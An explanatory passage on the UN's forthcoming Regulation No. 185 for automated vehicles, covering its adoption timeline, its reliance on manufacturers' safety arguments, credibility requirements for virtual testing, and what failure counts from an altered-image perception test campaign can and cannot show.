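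Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

These rules do not set a maximum number of test failures. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft global regulation relies on the manufacturer's safety argument rather than on explicit performance figures. A failure count therefore matters only as part of that argument, and the manufacturer has to show that the tests that produced the count are credible.

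It is unclear whether the UN rules cover altered recordings. Virtual testing is the closest category, because a test on altered recordings involves no driving and so is neither a track test nor a real-world test in the usual sense. If an authority accepts such a test as virtual evidence, the credibility criteria should apply to the editing tool. A proposed amendment from June, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For semImFuzz, the limitations would include missing shadows and the lack of distance information.

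Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that earlier UN guidelines for judging automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. For example, a comparison in fog on a quiet street would not by itself justify conclusions about snow at a busy junction. They also note that the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, allow idealised perception, in which the driving software receives correct information about its surroundings. A good result in those tests is therefore not evidence that the perception system works.

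Regulators have not settled all the details. Draft guidance for the new rules covers ways to assess a simulation's credibility, and a UN working group reviewed a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points that still needed agreement at a separate May workshop on virtual testing under other vehicle rules.

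For the invented campaign, the manufacturer could reasonably state that between about 180 and 295 of its 400 reported failures came from possible scenes, and describe the faults it found and repaired. This would support a claim that the manufacturer looks for perception faults and corrects them, but not a claim that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. To support the second claim, the manufacturer would need to know how often each situation occurs on the road, how well its altered images predict failures in real ones, and what the car does when its perception is wrong.
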